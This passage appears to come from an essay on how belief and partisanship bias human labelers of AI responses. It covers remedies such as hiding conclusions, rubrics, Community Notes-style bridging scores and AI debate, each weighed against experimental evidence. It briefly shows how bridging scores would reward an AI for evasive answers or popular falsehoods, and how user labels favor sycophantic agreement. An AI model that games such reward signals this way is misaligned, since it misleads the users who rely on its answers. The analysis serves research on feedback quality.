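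Paid labeling projects already have strangers judge responses whenever they send workers prompts written by other people. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers were such strangers, and they usually chose the correction. But no comparable group judged responses to its own misconceptions, so the study doesn't show whether strangers do better.

A stranger judging the answer knows less about what the user wanted. Someone who asks for a short explanation for their grandmother can tell at once whether the answer would suit her. Users also have less privacy when another person reads their questions, which matters most when those are medical or personal. One compromise is to let users say whether the answer addressed their question and have someone else judge whether it was correct.

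### An example: antibiotics for a cold

Suppose a user writes that they have had a cold for three days and are sure antibiotics will clear it up, then asks whether to take some left over from last year. The belief is wrong because viruses cause colds and antibiotics work against bacteria.

Response A recommends antibiotics for the user's cold, on the grounds that colds are infections and antibiotics kill the germs behind infections. It also describes a trial in which patients with bacterial pneumonia recovered faster on antibiotics. Response B advises against taking them. It explains the difference between viruses and bacteria, mentions side effects, and lists symptoms that would justify seeing a doctor.

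To compare the arrangements, give each influence on the label a size in log-odds. These sizes are invented:

- B's better reasoning counts 1 toward B.
- The labeler's own belief counts 1 toward whichever answer it supports.
- The wish to side with the user counts 0.6 toward A.
- Having written the prompt counts another 0.4 toward A.

For the user, the total is −1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, which gives a 73 percent chance of choosing A. For a stranger who shares the mistake, the total is 0.6, which gives 65 percent. For a stranger who knows better, it is −1 − 1 + 0.6 = −1.4, which gives 20 percent. The table shows the share of labels that would favor the wrong answer, depending on how many strangers share the mistake.

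| Arrangement | 30% of strangers share the mistake | 60% share it |
|---|---|---|
| The user labels | 73% | 73% |
| A stranger labels | 33% | 47% |
| A stranger labels without the user's opinion | 23% | 35% |
| A stranger labels without the final answers | 27% | 27% |

Bringing in strangers as labelers makes the biggest difference, and removing the user's opinion helps further. Hiding the final answers stops some labelers from applying a mistaken belief, but it also stops others from applying correct knowledge, so everyone has to judge the reasoning alone. With these numbers, hiding the answers works better than removing the user's opinion only if more than about 39 percent of the strangers share the mistake. A project that could recruit nurses should show them the answers so that they can use what they know.

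The last two rows also assume that the hiding works. Even without the sentence about being sure, the user is still asking about leftover antibiotics, so a labeler can guess what they hope to hear. Hiding what the answers recommend is nearly impossible here, because B has to explain that antibiotics don't work on viruses, which makes its recommendation obvious.

Scoring the reasoning first would at least record any flaws the labeler notices in it before they make the overall choice. A labeler who shares the mistake might still notice that a trial on bacterial pneumonia isn't about colds. A nurse could then use the second stage to reject A because its advice is wrong.

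### When the conclusion is the thing to judge

A journal can promise to publish a study whatever it finds, because a well-designed study of an important question is informative either way. This approach doesn't work for a developer comparing responses about antibiotics, because the user will act on the answer. A well-reasoned response that recommends the wrong drug is worse than a clumsy one that recommends the right drug.

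Many prompts call for responses with little to judge besides the conclusion. If someone asks for the boiling point of ethanol or the safe dose of a painkiller, a good response may be one line long, and hiding that line leaves nothing to compare. With moral questions, the whole argument reveals the position, so cutting the last sentence wouldn't conceal it.

Hiding the conclusion is more promising when it can be checked without relying on the labeler's opinion. In a statistics problem, a program could compare each response's final number with the known solution, while labelers judge how clearly the response explains the method without seeing that number. On the minimum wage, where the evidence is divided, labelers could compare how two responses describe the design and sample of the same study before reading what the study found. But to judge whether either response overstates the finding,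 they would then need to read both in full, and their beliefs could affect the label again.

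## Instructions, checklists, training and mixed panels

When labelers have to see the conclusion, a project can still try to change how they judge it. Journals have tried checklists, training, disclosure and discussion, and researchers have tested many of these in randomized trials. Few of the trials recorded reviewers' beliefs, so much of the evidence about belief comes from psychology experiments.

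### Asking raters to consider the opposite

Telling people to be fair may change little, because those who mark a study down for its result may well think they are already being fair. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested a more specific instruction. Participants who read evidence on a social issue had to ask themselves how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite. This reduced bias more than telling participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, had the same outcome.

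A labeling screen could include the question, "Would this reasoning convince you equally if it supported the other answer?" It could also show the labeler a version of the response with the conclusion swapped, but someone would have to write and check that version for every disputed pair. *AI assessment changes human behavior* includes a recent example of an instruction for people to imagine they are a judge or juror and write down reasons their expectations could be wrong. Writing these reasons takes time, so a project might ask for them only on disputed topics.

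According to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, people who consider the opposite may simply split the difference between the two possibilities, or feel less certain and choose the middle. Either habit would move a partisan labeler toward a tie, which is an improvement if the responses are equally good. But it would also move a pharmacist toward a tie between a response that gives a safe dose and one that gives a dangerous dose. Asking labelers to consider the opposite therefore suits scores for reasoning better than scores for correctness.

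Considering the opposite may also affect some scores but not others. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, an experiment on rating suppliers, a high starting figure inflated people's ratings. Considering the opposite lowered their cost ratings by about a third of a standard deviation but had no detectable effect on their service ratings.

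#### Warming up with reasoning problems

Drummond and Fischhoff (2019), in *Does "putting on your thinking cap" reduce myside bias*, tested whether people judge evidence more fairly after practicing scientific reasoning. They recruited supporters and opponents of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law. Each participant read a news-style article about one of two real studies that used the same method. One study found that the law had improved young adults' access to health care, and the other found no improvement. Some participants first solved 11 short problems about scientific evidence. In the third experiment, the researchers also told one group to apply those skills to the article.

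Participants rated the study on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much higher they rated it when it agreed with their view of the law:

| Experiment | Participants | No preparation | Problems first | Problems and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | 0.18 | 0.31 | – |
| 2 | 870 | 0.66 | 0.65 | – |
| 3 | 824 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

Solving the problems did not significantly reduce the bias in any of the experiments, but adding the instruction did (p = 0.03). Drummond and Fischhoff conclude that people need a clear signal to use their skills. That goes a little beyond the data, because in the third experiment the groups that solved the problems with and without the instruction differed by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance, and nobody received the instruction without the problems.

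In the third experiment, participants who scored higher on the reasoning problems showed more bias, so recruiting labelers by their test scores would not eliminate the bias.

In the last two experiments, participants also answered a factual question by choosing the best criticism of the study from three options, only one of which fitted the article. Whether the study agreed with their views made no detectable difference to their accuracy. Those who had solved the problems first did better (81 percent correct compared with 73 percent in one experiment, and 77 compared with 69 in the other).

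These participants were judging news articles, and labelers might respond differently after hundreds of tasks. *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021) includes a proposal for randomized experiments on crowdsourcing sites, with steps to reduce bias before, during and after labeling. The proposal recommends measuring the added expense, time and burnout as well as any reduction in bias.

### Training, checklists and rubrics

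Medical journals have had little success with training reviewers. Bruce and colleagues combined five comparisons involving 616 reviewers. The training included workshops, self-teaching packages, mentoring and editors' ratings of reviews, and it did not detectably improve the reviews. The evidence is weak, partly because many reviewers dropped out. In one trial of feedback, researchers assigned 150 reviewers but could analyze only 22. In a trial at the *British Medical Journal*, trained reviewers spent about as long on a paper as untrained ones but recommended rejection more often.

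Checklists have a similar record. In two trials at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish journal, a checklist of what a paper should report improved the final manuscripts by an estimated 0.19 standard deviations. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.22 to 0.61, so the checklist could have helped moderately or done slight harm. Adding a statistical reviewer to the usual reviewers worked better, improving manuscripts by an estimated 0.58 standard deviations (0.19 to 0.98). Both trials of adding a statistical reviewer were at the same journal and together covered 105 manuscripts.

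Bruce and colleagues excluded trials that tested reviewers for bias, so these results don't show whether training or checklists reduce it. The success of the statistical reviewers does suggest giving one part of the job to a specialist. In labeling, someone could check the citations and arithmetic in both responses before the labeler chooses between them, so that the labeler would learn of an invented citation even in a response they agree with.

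Drummond and Fischhoff cite earlier reviews which found that warning people about a bias, or describing it to them, had little effect, but that feedback on their performance might help. A labeling project can use its matched test pairs to give such feedback, for example, "You chose this answer 13 times out of 20 when it agreed with you and 7 times out of 20 when it didn't." About 8 percent of fair labelers would show a gap that large in either direction, so the project should discuss the result with the labeler without treating it as proof of bias.

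#### Whether separate scores escape the overall verdict

Labelers using a rubric give several scores, in the hope that their opinion of the conclusion won't affect all of them. The evidence from reviewing is mixed. Koehler's raters and the reviewers in the homeopathy trial showed less bias on specific questions than in their general verdicts, but the beliefs of Celniker's participants influenced their specific ratings too.

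Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, found that strong motives can affect every score on a form. At NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, they asked authors and others to rate paper reviews. They then picked out 418 pairs of reviews. In each pair, one review recommended accepting a paper, the other recommended rejecting it, and the same author had rated both. The two reviews were of similar length, and people other than the authors had rated them about equally good.

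Authors rated the favorable review 1.41 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also gave it higher marks for understanding the paper, covering what it should, supporting its claims and being constructive. Those four gaps averaged 1.13 points on a five-point scale. As a share of each scale, that average gap was slightly larger than the gap in the overall score. Authors have more at stake than most labelers, but a user who rates an answer to their own question is in a somewhat similar position.

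The wording of the items probably matters. Drummond and Fischhoff's participants rated six statements, such as whether the study was careful and its evidence convincing. Their ratings were so closely related that the researchers averaged them into one score. The question about the best criticism had a right answer, and participants' beliefs did not detectably affect how they answered it. A rubric for the minimum wage pair should therefore ask whether the response gives the sample size, whether its cited studies exist and whether it mentions evidence against its conclusion. An item such as "The reasoning is persuasive" lets labelers score the response by whether they agree with its conclusion.

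The project should also decide in advance how much each item counts, so that labelers can't give more weight to whichever item supports their side. Goldberg and colleagues found that people who gave the same four scores often gave different overall scores.

### Disclosing interests and names

Telling raters about a possible source of bias doesn't ensure that they correct for it. *The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial with 885 reviewers and 1,480 real manuscripts at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Half the reviewers saw the authors' full statements about payments and other interests. The average quality score was 2.74 out of 5 with disclosure and 2.70 without it. Disclosure did not lower the scores even for papers whose authors had conflicts.

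The trial was large enough to rule out an effect that editors would care about. The reviewers said conflicts of interest mattered and that they could correct for them. But when John and colleagues asked what score they would have given in the other group, their answers nearly matched their real scores. Perhaps no correction was necessary, because a reviewer who has checked the method may learn nothing more from knowing who paid for the study.

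Being aware of one's own bias may not help much either. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which human judges who were familiar with a bias were as likely to follow it as those who weren't. Adding a paragraph about confirmation bias to the labeling guidelines is therefore unlikely to be enough.

Journals have also tried telling reviewers that their names would be revealed to other reviewers, the authors or the public. Bruce and colleagues found that this improved reviews slightly, by 0.14 standard deviations, and cut the odds of a recommendation to reject by nearly half. Labelers may also take more care if they know that someone will read their reasons. But they may instead choose whatever they think that reader prefers, particularly if the reader decides whether they keep their job.

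### Checking the raters

In many projects, experienced people check labelers' work, but the checkers can make the same kinds of mistake. Goldberg and colleagues tested this by padding ten real reviews with text that added no information. They repeated the summary, copied out the paper's abstract and spelled out the options from the review form, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They then randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to rate either an original or a padded version.

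The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.73 for the originals. If one person rated each version, the padded one would score higher 64 percent of the time, with ties split evenly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.58. The padding raised the coverage score most, although the padded reviews covered nothing extra.

A project that grades labelers on their written explanations could therefore reward explanations that are long or that reach the checker's own conclusion. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that confirmation bias can lead a checker to accept inaccurate labels or judge acceptable ones too harshly. Seeded errors are a safer test of a labeler because the project knows the right answer before anyone checks the work.

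### Second thoughts and discussion

Raters may hesitate to revise a judgment once they have made it. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, looked for this tendency, known as anchoring, among 108 researchers who reviewed an invented paper. Some of them saw an animated graph of the main result frozen at an early frame, where the proposed method barely improved on the alternative. After these researchers had submitted their scores, Liu and colleagues blamed the frozen graph on a technical error, showed them the full animation and let them revise.

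The frozen graph had lowered the initial scores for the paper's evaluation. The revised scores were about the same as those of researchers who had seen the full animation from the start, so there was no sign of anchoring. However, the correction was unambiguous and the researchers had no reason to resist it. Someone who has just rejected an answer about abortion may be less willing to revise their choice. Still, the result is a reason to let labelers reconsider after a fact-check, as long as the project keeps both the original and revised choices.

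Discussion with other raters is less promising. In *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) tested whether the first person to speak sways the rest. For 1,544 borderline papers at the machine learning conference ICML 2020, they asked either the most favorable or the least favorable reviewer to open the discussion. The requests worked fairly well, as the most favorable reviewer opened 53 percent of discussions when asked to and 9 percent when the least favorable reviewer was asked instead.

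The conference accepted 21 percent of papers in the group where favorable reviewers were asked to go first and 25 percent in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and herding would have produced a difference in the opposite direction. In both groups, reviewers tended to move toward the average of their initial scores.

That is reassuring about who speaks first, but it also means that discussion barely changed the panel's average opinion. If most members start with the same bias, averaging their views won't remove it. Stelmakh and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which discussion made the members of a panel agree more with each other but brought separate panels judging the same submission no closer together. Labelers should therefore record their choices before they talk, because if five of them discuss a pair until they agree, their labels are closer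 to one independent label than to five.

### Why a panel needs different beliefs

Suppose two responses are equally good and each labeler has a 70 percent chance of choosing the one that matches their belief. If a panel has five labelers who all agree with response A, on average 70 percent of their choices will favor A, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 500 such labelers, the average is the same but the standard deviation falls to 2 points. The larger panel gives a more precise estimate of a preference that has nothing to do with quality. If 250 of the 500 hold the opposite belief, the share favoring A will be close to 50 percent.

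A project that can't recruit equal numbers can give the smaller group more weight. With 80 labelers on one side and 20 on the other, A would win 62 percent of the labels. Counting each of the 20 four times brings the expected share back to 50 percent, whereas a majority vote would strengthen the more common view. Weighting reduces precision, because the 100 weighted labels carry only as much information as 64 ordinary ones. It also requires knowing what labelers believe about each topic, and it can't cancel a preference they all share.

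Balance is the wrong goal when one side is mistaken. A panel split evenly between people who think antibiotics cure colds and people who know they don't would be worse than a panel of nurses.

### Bridging between viewpoints

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, looks for approval from people who usually disagree. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The scoring method treats each rating as a sum of four parts:

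$$\text{rating} = \mu + \text{rater leniency} + \text{note quality} + (\text{rater viewpoint} \times \text{note viewpoint})$$

The constant μ is the general level of ratings. A computer estimates the other values from the pattern of ratings, so nobody has to state their politics. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that, in practice, a negative rater viewpoint corresponds to left-leaning ratings and a positive one to right-leaning ratings. X shows a note publicly if its quality score is above a threshold.

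In a simplified example, 80 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 have a viewpoint of +1. The constant is 0.5, and all the raters are equally lenient.

| Note | Average from the 80 | Average from the 20 | Average from all 100 | Quality | Note viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.05 | −0.35 |
| Broadly accepted | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |

An ordinary average ranks the one-sided note first. The bridging model attributes most of that note's approval to the match between its viewpoint and the raters' (−1 × −0.35 = 0.35), leaving a quality score of only 0.05. The broadly accepted note has no such match, so its approval counts as quality. With these viewpoints, the quality score depends on the midpoint between the two groups' averages, regardless of group size.

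The method also scores notes conservatively when they have few ratings. Li and Bakker explain that it pulls every quality score toward zero with a fixed force, which has less effect as ratings accumulate. If that force had the weight of five ratings, a note with a true quality of 0.20 would score 0.10 after five ratings and 0.18 after 50.

A labeling project could add the same terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

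$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = (\text{quality}_A - \text{quality}_B) + \text{labeler viewpoint} \times (\text{viewpoint}_A - \text{viewpoint}_B)$$

Leniency cancels out because a lenient labeler is lenient toward both responses. Suppose labelers with a viewpoint of −1 choose A 80 percent of the time and those with a viewpoint of +1 choose it 40 percent of the time. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, so the quality gap is their average, 0.49. If four fifths of the labelers came from the first group, A would win 72 percent of the time, and ordinary training would produce a gap of 0.94.

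Estimating labelers' viewpoints requires each labeler to judge many items that others have also judged, and most projects don't collect such data. One or a few labels per pair, spread across a large workforce, may not be enough. A single left-to-right political scale would also miss beliefs that don't follow party lines.

#### Bland answers and unpopular truths

The bridging formula has no term for truth. Suppose an AI correctly says that a vaccine does not cause a disease, and one side rates the response 1 while the other rates it 0. Its quality score is 0. A vague response that advises people to ask their doctor might get 0.6 from both sides, for a score of 0.10. The model would reward a developer's AI for avoiding the question, and it would give an even higher score to a false claim that both sides believe.

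Li and Bakker collected field data on what kind of text appeals across viewpoints. From November 2025 to January 2026, their AI system wrote 1,614 notes on X, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

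Raters more often said the AI notes had neutral language and good sources. Better sourcing improves a fact-check, but neutral language could also win approval for a note that contains very little information. The ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Bridging therefore suits questions where a good answer should be acceptable to people with different values, such as a summary of the arguments over abortion. Where the evidence settles a question, a project should check the answer against the evidence and use bridging, if at all, to choose between correct answers that differ in tone.

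### Debate in front of people with known beliefs

A project can also show labelers arguments for and against each response. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In labeling, a separate AI model could defend each response and point out mistakes in the other. The 1979 death penalty experiment is a reason to doubt that this would prevent bias, because its students read a defense and a critique of each study and were still biased.

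Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 121 factual claims about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 skeptics. Each person judged a claim true or false, questioned two AI debaters over three rounds and then judged it again. In other sessions, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was right half the time. All the AI systems could cite reference sources. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments:

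| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Skeptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Debate helped both mainstream judges and skeptics by about 7 points. When the single adviser argued for a wrong answer to judges who had started with the right one, only 49 percent of them kept their answer. Debate's advantage over the adviser was large for mainstream judges, but for skeptics it was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

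The two groups' overall outlook made surprisingly little difference before the debates, when their answers were right 64 and 62 percent of the time. Many of the claims, such as how well homemade masks filter particles, may not have divided mainstream people from skeptics. The judges' confidence in each claim is a better measure of how debate affects firm beliefs. Among judges who began with a wrong answer, debate corrected 62 percent of those with low confidence, 50 percent with moderate confidence and 33 percent with high confidence. Debate seems to help least when judges are highly confident, which is also when they are most likely to give belief-confirming labels.

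In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges on ten less familiar topics, including the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each judge read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028), while a single adviser produced no improvement.

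The judges started below 50 percent accuracy, so some of that gain could have come from people abandoning a wrong answer and guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people. For a group that size, the 95 percent confidence interval for the final accuracy is about 47 to 68 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered. Accuracy on those rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

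Combining several judges' verdicts in a weighted vote gave the best human result, a rise from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Both studies used claims with known answers, so neither shows whether debate makes people fairer on questions of value. A session in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes, which would be most of the time some labelers have for a task. A project would probably have to limit debates to pairs that divide its labelers by belief.

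AI judges are cheaper, but it is less clear that debate helps them. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges given the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of different people were right 78.5 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8 percent for AI judges without such roles. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8 to 90.4 percent but may have lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4, which fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent (p = 0.068). Adding more AI judges did not significantly help.

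A panel's makeup also affected who persuaded whom. In panels of similar judges, minority members who started with the right answer abandoned it more often than minority members who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed.
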